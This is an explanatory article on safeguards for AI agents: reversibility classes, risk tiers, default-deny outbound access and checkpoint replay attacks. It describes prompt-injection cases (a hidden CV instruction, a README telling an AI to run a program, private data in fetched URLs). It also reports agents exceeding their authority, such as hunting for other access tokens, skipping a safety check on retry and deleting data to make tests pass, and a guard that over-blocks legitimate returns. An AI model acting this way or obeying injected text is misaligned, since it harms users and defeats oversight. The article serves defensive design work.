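# Grading AI Agent Actions by Reversibility and External Reach, and the Case for Denying Outbound Access by Default

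## What can an AI agent do, and how can data leave through it?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or querying databases. It acts on the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. It is built on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent does harm as soon as it deletes the wrong file or publishes a password, and some such actions can't be undone.

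Operators have two safeguards that do not depend on the model always choosing well. They can grade actions by severity, reversibility and external reach (how far the effects extend to people or systems outside the principal's control), and let the agent act alone only on the milder grades. They can also block the agent's outbound connections except those opened for a stated purpose. These safeguards act on the loop that connects the model to its tools and on the network around it.

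### From request to action

The model only requests actions, and ordinary software executes them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the process. The developer supplies a list of tools and the form of input that each one accepts. The model uses that list and the user's request to produce either a prose answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The software reads the structured request, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then makes another request or gives a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools or the software halts it.

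A tool call is one such request, with its arguments. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) lists reading a document, sending an email and transferring funds as typical operations; the software may pass the call to a function on the same machine, to a cloud service or to a server that someone else runs. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the usual tools as web browsing, code execution, files and databases, outside services such as mail and payments, and messages to other agents.

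A model's tool call is only a request, so software can refuse it or hold it for a person to decide before anything happens. Whether the developer's application can do this depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and page fetching, on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished by the time the application receives a reply. The developer can choose whether to enable such a tool, but the application usually can't inspect each call before it runs.

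Tool results also become part of the model's input. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on securing agents that manage computer infrastructure, concludes that data returned by any tool can influence which tool the agent picks next. Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next, so a harmful line of text can outlast the task in which the agent read it.

### When text acts as an instruction

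Prompt injection exploits this return path. It happens when an agent reads a piece of text and follows it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Security specialists call this variety indirect prompt injection because the candidate does it without access to the recruiter's system.

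David C's title makes a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by passing the user's input to the database in a way that guarantees it will never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they process the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predict what follows. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by marking the untrusted passages or training the model to give them less weight, but David C doubts that anyone will remove the problem completely.

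An agent that writes software encounters untrusted text in many places. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a coding assistant whose user asks it to find a popular project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README (the introductory file that comes with most software) telling any AI to download and run a certain program. If the assistant adds that instruction to its plan and has a tool for running commands, it installs the attacker's program. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires only a public file and two ordinary tools.

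### Routes out

Egress is traffic that leaves the agent's environment for an outside destination. Most of it is harmless, such as the requests an agent sends to look up a manual or download a library. Exfiltration is the harmful case. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) uses the definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". In practice, the word refers to protected data that reaches a party not entitled to it, so whether a transfer counts as exfiltration depends on its content and recipient as well as its direction.

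The operator has to decide what counts as "outside". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a second model screens the agent's riskier actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this screening initially treats only the repository in which the agent is working as trusted. Users can add their organisation's other repositories, storage and internal services.

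A web request is the most obvious way across that boundary. Some requests carry a body of content, as when a person submits a form, and an agent can place a file there. A request that only fetches a page also sends information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attacker who induces a model to open a web address on the attacker's site with a private value, such as the user's email address, added to the end. The site records the full web address in its log, where the attacker can read it, regardless of what the page contains or whether it exists. The user may see nothing, because software also makes such requests in the background to load an image or preview a link.

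Data can also leave through messages. An email goes to the recipient specified in the tool call, and anyone can read a comment on a public web page. Even a message that seems to stay inside a company can trigger a web request. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that chat services such as Slack and Discord automatically fetch any posted link to display its title and picture. If an agent posts a link with private data in the address, this fetch sends the data to the site's owner, even though the agent never opened the link.

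Agents that write software can leak data in more ways because their work involves uploading things. An agent can push (upload) code to a repository controlled by a stranger, or put a file on a sharing service and hand out the link. Anthropic reports that one agent, trying to share a script for debugging, composed a command to publish it as a Gist, a snippet hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic counts the attempt as exfiltration even though no attacker was involved, because the user might have considered the script confidential.

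A leak usually takes two steps, and each may be permissible alone. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email. It can email a confidential document outside the company without exceeding either permission. Checking each call separately, with no record of what the agent has already read, misses this kind of leak.

The terms for closing these routes come from network security. A sandbox limits which files, processes and networks an agent can reach. Some sandboxes cut off the network entirely, while the one OpenAI uses for small applications built inside ChatGPT detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. An allowlist names the destinations or operations that the operator has expressly permitted. NIST's *whitelist* entry, which uses the older name, gives hosts, email addresses and applications as examples of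 what the list may contain. Default denial blocks everything the operator has not expressly permitted. NIST's catalogue of security controls has a version for networks, which myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception* reproduces, and it covers outbound as well as inbound traffic.

Under default denial, an operation that is not on the allowlist fails. A system can have an allowlist without working this way. In the Claude Code mode described above, operations on the list run at once, but many others go to the second model for a decision.

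### Why an agent takes a harmful action

An agent sometimes mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) for its own. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the company's computing cluster, chose the job whose name looked most similar and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague.

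In other cases, an attacker misleads the agent through text it reads, which is called prompt injection. The harm is then deliberate, unlike the harm from an honest mistake, because the attacker looks for the agent's most useful capability to exploit. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker could use the agent's tools directly.

An agent may also understand its task but exceed what the principal authorised in pursuing it, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. One agent searched configuration files for other access tokens it might use after a login failed partway through a task. Another agent tried again when a safety check stopped a software release, using an option that skips the check. Anthropic finds this behaviour hard to catch because the agent's reasoning isn't hostile and each step resembles competent problem-solving.

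The causes are harder to separate in a real log than in theory. Anthropic attributes the deletion of some remote branches to overeagerness, but it also says the agent misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds just as much like an error. Anthropic also lists a model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause. At the time of the post, the company tested each new model for this but did not see it in practice. The cause matters little when stopping a harmful call, since Anthropic's answer is always to block the action, but it matters more for prevention. For example, a clear label on the shared database helps an agent that would otherwise mistake it for a test copy, but it won't stop an attacker who wants the database deleted.

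### A failing build

Suppose a software team keeps its code in a private repository, a store of files and their history that only the team can open. The build, the automated process that assembles and tests the code, has started failing, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. One configuration file in the repository holds a credential, in this case the password to the team's database. The agent might make any of these eight calls.

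| Call | Why the agent might make it |
|---|---|
| Read a file | To find the line or setting behind the error |
| Edit a file | To correct that line |
| Run the tests | To see whether the correction works |
| Download a package | The build needs a library by outside programmers, and the installed copy is missing or out of date |
| Fetch a documentation page | The library's manual may explain the error message |
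| Push a branch | To upload the changed code so that colleagues can review it |
| Post a public issue comment | To ask the library's authors about the error, on a page that anyone can read |
| Delete a database table | To clear old data that seems to make the tests fail |

The agent could take any of these steps simply to get the build working. But once it has read the configuration file, the password is part of the conversation, and any later tool call that contains text can include it. The agent might paste an error log containing the password into the public comment. It might also follow a hidden instruction in the documentation page and add the password to the next address it fetches. Running the tests can leak data less visibly, because the tests execute code from the repository and the downloaded package, and that code can make its own network connections, which never appear as tool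 calls.

Similarly, an agent could delete the database table because it believes the table holds only test data. It could also know what the table holds and empty it anyway, using a password it found that the developer never mentioned, because an empty table would make the tests pass.

The team therefore has to decide whether to allow each call, allow it but require a report afterwards, hold it for approval, or refuse it. This is manageable with a list of eight calls.

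A grading scheme also needs a rule for the many calls that nobody put on the list. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on restricting agents to known patterns of behaviour, describes their execution as inherently "unbounded", since an agent can combine its tools in any order. Even for a simple request such as summarising recent emails, nobody knows the sequence of steps beforehand. A short list of tools does little to limit the agent, because it also chooses the arguments. With a single tool that runs commands, it can run the tests, upload the repository or delete the table. When a user switches on Claude Code's screened mode, the software suspends any standing permission that it recognises as allowing arbitrary commands, but Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions will always be incomplete.

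A team can set its system to allow an unforeseen call unless a rule forbids it, or to block the call unless a rule permits it. The team can also refer the call to a person or a second model, but that reviewer still needs a rule for whether to allow or block it when in doubt.

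## When can an agent's action be undone?

A rule for unlisted calls has to judge them by some property, and one candidate is whether the principal could undo their effects. That depends on the principal's records and authority as well as on the action. A team that deletes a database table by mistake can restore it from a backup made a minute earlier, but without a backup the same command destroys the data.

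*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4, as a shared vocabulary for whether a tool call can be undone. A class describes what a call does when it succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctioning tools. A call with several effects is classed by the effect that is hardest to undo. The software puts any call it doesn't recognise in R4.

The pair tested the example tools below. Three belong to Git, a program that records versions of code, and two to SQLite, a small database program.

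| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Show the changes chosen for the next commit (a saved snapshot of the code) |
| R1, restorable | The principal writes back the recorded earlier state | Make a commit |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, known cost | Create a database table |
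| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Clear the list of changes chosen for the next commit |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists, because the call discloses information or destroys something for good | Overwrite rows in a database |

The classes don't account for severity. Clearing the list of changes staged for the next Git commit is usually a nuisance at worst, but it is in the same class, R3, as changing people's access rights.

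Waghmare and Sufi have labelled 536 tools in a public registry. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and the other 88 in the three classes in between. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and the counts reflect what tools exist rather than how often agents use them.

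### Restoration and compensation

Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three conditions:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent can't undo a settings change without permission to change the settings back, even if an audit log records every old setting. In the failing build from the previous section, the agent's file edit can be undone if the team has the old version and nobody outside has used the new one.

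A disclosure can never meet the condition about outsiders, so the scheme puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. It grades side effects less strictly. If changing a record happens to trigger an alert, the class depends on whether the principal can restore the record. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every possible alert as a disclosure will assign higher classes.

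Compensation, the standard for R2, allows some difference from the original state to remain. A refund returns the money but leaves two entries on the bank statement, and cancelling a flight may incur a fee. An action qualifies as R2 only if the principal accepts the remaining difference and knows an upper limit on the cost, so a refund button alone doesn't put a payment in R2.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use a similar division for agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. They relate it to the saga pattern, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long transaction with another that counteracts it. They argue that better planning can't remove the burden of compensating for a step the agent has already taken. If an irreversible step conflicts with the new request, the agent can no longer satisfy that request in full. Changing the tools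 or the order of work helps, for instance by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

Researchers disagree about how to class a sent message. Zhai and colleagues class an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi would put a message to an outsider in R4. The right class depends on the mistake, since a correction can repair an email that gave the wrong meeting time but not one that contained a customer list. If a scheme grades the call before anyone knows what the mistake will be, its designers have good reason to choose the stricter class.

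Fetching a web page is similarly difficult to grade, because the address can carry private data out. Zhai and colleagues count it as an action that changes nothing, and the registry's fetch tool is in R0. Waghmare and Sufi handle this risk with a separate session guard. Once the agent has read data during a session, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an allowlist.

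### Tests of undo

Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery on small files, databases and web forms they made for the purpose. They chose cases to probe particular claims, so the counts show what can go wrong, not how often.

The file tests compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The researchers saved copies of four text files and applied an agent's edit to each file. In some runs, another writer then edited the file. The first method restored the whole saved copy. The second did so only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file in order to remove only the agent's changes. Each result below held for all four files.

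| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole copy | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later work erased | Undo deferred, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later work erased | Undo deferred, later work kept | Undo deferred, later work kept |

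Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later work in all eight runs that contained any. The restored file exactly matched its starting state in those runs, so a check that only compared the two would have passed. Checking an undo therefore requires confirming both that the mistake is gone and that other people's work remains. In another 12 of the 48 observations, no saved copy was available, so the edit fell back to grade R4 and the software withheld it.

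The Git and SQLite tests covered six tools in 16 situations, with two sets of sample text for each, and a complete repeat gave the same results. The registry puts making a commit in R1 because a soft reset, which moves the history back and leaves the files alone, should undo it. In both runs, this worked for an ordinary commit, but when the agent committed during an unfinished merge, the reset restored the history and files but lost the markers that record the merge as pending. The R1 label therefore needs a condition.

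Later work also interfered with undoing a commit. After a contributor added a commit on top of the agent's, moving the history back one step removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file survived on disk. A guard that checked for newer commits before undoing anything deferred the undo and kept the contributor's commit.

In SQLite, deleting a newly created table restored the database's earlier contents and structure in both ordinary runs. If the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left an empty internal table that SQLite uses for counting. The action is labeled R2 because of this leftover table, since a principal may accept the result but it isn't the exact earlier state. When someone had added a row to the new table before the undo, deleting the table also destroyed that row, although the database then looked just as it had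 at the start.

The tool that overwrites database rows is in R4, but its changes could be reversed if the researchers had saved the old values beforehand. The tool committed each change before returning, so a later rollback command could not undo it. Instead, a second update wrote the saved values back, which worked in both isolated runs. This update also worked when someone had since edited a different row, and it left the newer value in place when someone had edited the same row.

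Closing a browser tab gave the most varied results. The researchers tested 46 cases in Chromium (the open-source browser that Chrome is built on), 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari, and ran each case twice. Reopening the closed tab recovered an unsaved draft from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three recovered the draft if the page had saved every change to the browser's local storage. None recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor. Opening the address again instead of reopening the tab lost the unsaved drafts in every browser. The researchers operated Safari through its menus and automated the other two, so the difference in method may partly explain why Safari's results differed.

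A tool's name therefore isn't enough to tell whether an action can be undone. Closing a tab may lose nothing on one page but an hour's writing on another. A local commit is usually restorable, but *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) treats merging code into a protected shared branch as irreversible, since a local rollback can't cleanly undo it.

Waghmare and Sufi's software allows for some of this variation. Each tool starts with a class based on its broadest effect, and rules can lower that class for narrowly described arguments. The rules can't rely on how a command looks, because a database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may still call a function that changes something. An operator can also lower a class by arranging for a saved copy, but the software must confirm the copy before the call runs. A saved copy can't lower the class of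 a disclosure.

### How reliable are the labels?

People still have to decide which class each tool belongs in, and there is little evidence that they would agree. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the registry, spread across all five classes, and rated 148 of them. For 139 of those, an AI system proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. Of the 148 ratings, only 75 matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

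Sufi's ratings agreed with the registry mostly at the ends of the scale, matching it for 28 of the 34 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4. Of the 31 tools in R1, only one stayed there, while 15 moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Moving a tool out of R1 matters because the scheme suggests letting an agent make an R1 call and report it afterwards, but for R2 it suggests asking first or working within an approved budget.

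Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could undo it. Some of it was error, as when the AI system recommended R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

Waghmare and Sufi caution that the match rate does not measure the registry's accuracy or refute the classes. A small lab was testing its own scheme, and a coauthor who had seen AI suggestions supplied the only set of ratings. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the researchers derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks show only that the software applies the rules as written. The registry also differs from the safety hints that tool makers attach to their own tools in 118 of 481 comparable cases, but the comparison does not show which is wrong.

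### Relative reachability

Earlier research tried to measure irreversibility without labelling each action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to discourage an agent from doing needless damage without listing everything it might damage. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The method subtracts a penalty from that reward. The penalty should be large enough to outweigh the small gain from a shortcut that breaks a vase, but too small to stop an agent from breaking eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

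An obvious penalty would ask whether the agent can return to a baseline state. But once it has broken one vase, returning is impossible, and breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent can no longer reach:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline, *S* is the set of all possible states, and |*S*| is the number of those states. In the simplest version, which assumes a world without chance, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* in any number of steps, and 0 otherwise. The formula then gives the share of all possible states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

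Suppose a database table and its backup can each exist or not, which makes four states:

1. The table exists without a backup.
2. The table and the backup both exist.
3. Only the backup exists.
4. Neither exists.

The agent starts with a table and no backup. It can copy the table to make a backup, delete the table or the backup, and restore the table from the backup. It can therefore reach all four possible states, in which both exist, only the table exists, only the backup exists, or neither exists. Once neither exists, nothing can bring the data back.

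If the agent deletes the table without first backing it up, it can reach only the state in which neither the table nor a backup exists. It can no longer reach the other three of the four states, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3/4. If it makes a backup and then deletes the table, it can still reach all four states after each step, so the penalty is zero both times.

If the agent emails the table's contents to a stranger, the table is still there and every state remains reachable, so the penalty is zero. The penalty reflects the disclosure only if the designer adds the stranger's knowledge to the description of the world, which doubles the number of states to eight. After the email, the agent can't reach the four states in which the stranger hasn't learned the contents, so the penalty is 4/8, or one half. The penalty would be the same whether the table held office phone numbers or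 medical records, because the formula gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more, but someone would have to supply or teach those weights.

The baseline also affects what the agent learns. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, the relative reachability penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone. They avoided this by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its last action.

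All these tests took place in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other state, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical in more complex environments. Later work has also used small test worlds. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports large reductions in harmful steps from a method that reverses bad moves, but only in two simple worlds, one about a cliff and one about a taxi.

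### Searching for an inverse action

An agent with business tools has no complete list of the states it could reach. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a person to record, for each tool that changes data, whether another tool reverses its effects exactly, whether they can be reversed under some condition, or whether another tool compensates for them at a loss. The person also marks tools that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system.

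Before the agent's call runs, POLAR works backwards through the proposed steps and looks for a way to undo each one, checking any conditions against the current database. In the tests, exact reversals scored 1, conditional ones 0.99, and compensations 0.855 or 0.81, depending on the loss. Irreversible steps and outside effects score zero. The sequence gets the lowest score of any of its steps, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a way to undo every step.

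Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they had outside effects, though customers may legitimately ask for either. With one model, it blocked returns of delivered items 150 times.

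The tests don't show that searching for an inverse helps more than refusing nearly every change. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, a version with no usable inverse actions improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues didn't run the undo sequences that POLAR found, and task scores don't measure how much harm it prevented. POLAR's practical advantage is that an operator can inspect the reason for each refusal.

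### Why restoring a checkpoint isn't enough

Many agent programs have an undo feature that saves checkpoints of the agent's conversation and local state, which the user can restore if something goes wrong. Restoring a checkpoint removes the agent's memory of everything it has done since the checkpoint, but a bank or cloud service that received a request from the agent in that time still has a record of it.

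*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can duplicate a payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent creates a reference number and the bank makes the transfer. A faulty reply from a service that Bob controls then crashes the agent, and the software restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent tries again with a new reference number. Banks use these numbers to recognise repeated requests, so the bank treats the second transfer as new and Bob receives $1,000.

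Ordinary programs avoid this by sending exactly the same request when they retry. A language model writes the request afresh and may change details, even on settings meant to make its output repeatable. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Claude Code, using the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect only once.

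Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. An employee lets the agent delete the data, rewinds it to the moment after the approval, and tells it to delete another customer's data with the same token. This worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used tokens.

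Zheng and colleagues propose software, ACRFence, that keeps a separate log of irreversible calls. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent receives the earlier result and the call does not run again. If the purpose has changed, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. The researchers tested the attacks but not this defence, and they note that the model could make mistakes or be deceived.

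The log is meant to prevent a second payment, but it doesn't reverse the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares ACRFence with other recovery systems for agents, including one that saves local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. All of these systems still depend on the outside provider to handle effects that have already reached it.

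## How are actions graded and sorted into tiers?

A bank may be able to cancel both a mistaken $5 payment and a mistaken $50,000 one, but few people would give an agent the same freedom with both. Operators therefore grade severity and external reach as well as reversibility. Severity is how much harm an action does if it is wrong, before any recovery. External reach is how far an action's effects extend beyond the principal's control. Together, the grades place each action in a risk tier, and all actions in a tier receive the same treatment: run, notify, ask or refuse.

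### How severity and reach differ from reversibility

Deleting the only copy of a local file is irreversible, but it affects nobody outside the organisation. How much harm it does depends on the file. Losing a temporary log does none, but a company could need months of work to replace a year of lost accounts.

A small refund is almost the opposite case. It reaches an outsider as soon as the money arrives, but a mistaken refund costs the shop only a few dollars, and the shop can charge the customer again or accept the loss. If the shop required approval for every action with outside effects, someone would spend the day reviewing refunds.

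Fetching a web page whose address contains private text permanently discloses that text. The fetch changes nothing on the principal's own systems, so a grader who looks only at what the call modified will find nothing to undo. The severity of the disclosure depends on the text, which could be anything from a harmless search term to a password.

How far a push reaches may depend on something the tool call doesn't show. An agent might push its changes to a private branch that only the team can open and that the team can later delete. But if the team's software automatically publishes each new version of that branch on its public website, the same push shows the changes to anyone who visits. The team can restore the old page, but if the new one contained a password, visitors may already have seen it.

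A scheme based on only one property will handle some of these cases badly. *SemaClaw*, a 2026 paper on personal AI agents, sorts tools by reach. It lets the agent use tools that stay within its own software, such as a search of its memory, and requires the user's consent for each call to anything beyond. It counts file operations as external, so it would ask for consent in all four cases above, but it would also ask about every file the agent opens.

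*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more permissive and uses three tiers. Read-only calls, such as web searches and file reads, are logged and run without approval. The user is notified of medium-risk actions, such as saving a draft email, and must approve any that are high-risk, irreversible or expensive. This spares the user many interruptions, but fetching a web page looks like a read-only call, so an agent that put private text in the URL would probably send it without needing approval.

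### Grading a whole agent

Some schemes grade the agent instead of its individual actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) uses three factors to decide how closely software should monitor an agent as it works. The factors are stakes, which is close to severity; reversibility; and affordances, meaning what the agent's design enables it to do, such as remembering things between sessions or choosing and combining tools on its own.

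The examples of irreversible actions are starting a financial transaction, deleting or overwriting data, and sending a communication, and external reach is not a separate factor. The small refund and the deleted file therefore fall in the same group, and only the stakes can separate them. Affordances are a good reason to watch an agent more closely, since an agent that combines tools freely can make errors that build up over several steps. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular call should run.

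*Know Your Risks*, Stanford University's guide to AI agents, also grades whole systems. It requires people to classify an AI system as Low, Moderate or High risk before they deploy it, based on the system's data, the actions it can take, its influence on decisions, and its autonomy and exposure to outsiders. A chatbot that only searches and summarises low-risk data is Low. A system that can take actions that are hard or impossible to reverse is High, and needs human oversight, an annual review and a tested kill switch.

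The tier descriptions overlap because a system needs only one of the listed features to fit a tier. An agent that handles only low-risk data but can delete it permanently fits both Low and High. Assigning each system to the highest tier it fits would settle such cases.

Stanford separately groups agents by whom they serve. It names exfiltration as the main risk of assistants that serve one person, such as GitHub Copilot, and reputational and legal problems as the main risk of agents that deal with the public. An assistant used by one person can still send data anywhere, so the size of an agent's audience is a poor guide to its external reach.

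Stanford lists the kinds of individual action that a person should approve, instead of grading them. They are external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to official records. The list covers the refund, the deleted file and, if someone recognises it as a deployment, the push, but it doesn't mention fetching a page.

A grade for the whole agent helps an organisation decide how much supervision to set up, but it is too broad to govern each step. The coding agent in the failing build can delete a database table, so it would be graded High even while reading a file.

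### Hints from the makers of tools

The Model Context Protocol lets whoever makes a tool attach four hints about its behaviour. Each hint is either true or false.

| Hint | What "true" means | Value if the maker gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, not just add to it | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
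| Open-world | The tool may deal with people or systems outside | True |

The defaults are deliberately cautious, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. If a tool comes without hints, the client (the program that connects the agent to the tool) should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches external systems. The official Model Context Protocol documentation adds that the destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only.

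Many tools come without hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A dishonest developer can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked how a client could use a hint it can't trust. The project decided to treat every hint as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A company can therefore rely on hints from its own servers and ignore those from unknown servers.

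Even an accurate hint can mislead a client about a page fetch. Fetching changes nothing, so the maker can honestly mark the tool read-only, and the Model Context Protocol blog gives skipping confirmation as an example of how a client might use that hint. Only the open-world hint indicates that the call contacts outside systems. A client that checks only the read-only hint will let the agent fetch an address containing a password, which sends the password to the outside server.

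The meaning of "open-world" also depends on where the tool runs. A company may count anything beyond its own network as outside, while an individual user may count anything beyond a single laptop.

### Comparing the hints with reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes, R0 to R4, to see how much can be learned from the hints about whether an action can be undone. Read-only tools became R0, and all other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they weren't. Of the 536 tools in their registry, 481 had hints to compare, and the converted class differed from the registry's label for 118 of those 481 (24.5%).

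The registry's labels are unverified drafts, so this figure isn't the hints' error rate. The count also depends on how Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints. Their conversion never produces R2, the class for actions the principal can compensate for, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were certain to differ.

Most of the other disagreements have a similar cause. For 81 of the 118 tools, the conversion gave R4 and the registry gave a lower class. The conversion assigns R4 to every open-world tool that can change something, so a tool that edits a draft on an outside website would get R4 even if the website kept every earlier version. A tool whose maker supplied no hints would also get R4 by default.

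The choice of labels would still affect what an agent may do. If an operator required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, 61 tools would need approval under one set of labels but not the other. Of these, 20 would need it only under the registry's labels and 41 only under the hints. Ten tools were rated R0 under the hints and R4 under the registry, the widest gap possible.

### How often do agents take irreversible actions?

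Labels on tools don't show how often agents use the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). The study then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

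The vast majority of the calls were low-risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, higher than the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications, even though reading a record changes nothing. Planting hidden code to steal access keys averaged 6.0, but the researchers believe many of the apparent thefts were security tests.

Claude judged that only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, were irreversible. The study's example is an email to a customer. Claude also judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way.

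These are Claude's estimates. The researchers couldn't inspect the underlying calls because of privacy rules, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. It also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds. But some customers may have safeguards that Claude couldn't see.

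The sample may also differ from the way most organisations use agents. It covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Because the researchers sampled individual calls, an agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for far more than one that finishes in three steps. They also couldn't link calls into complete sessions, which makes it harder to spot a leak that takes several steps.

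Anthropic's 0.8% figure is a share of calls, while the 21.5% in R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's registry is a share of tools, so the two can differ widely without conflicting. Suppose an agent has ten tools, two of which do irreversible things. If it makes 500 calls during a job and uses those two tools four times, then 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls are.

The two figures are also based on different judgements, since the registry labels a tool by its broadest effect, while Claude judged what each call appeared to do in context. Neither figure measures harm. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions, and a single one could cause serious damage.

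### Combining several grades

A scheme that grades each action on several scales needs a rule for combining the grades into a single tier. Suppose a team scores each action's severity, irreversibility and reach from 1 to 5. Deleting a table of customer orders that has no backup might score 4, 5 and 1. A mildly harmful public post might score 2, 4 and 5.

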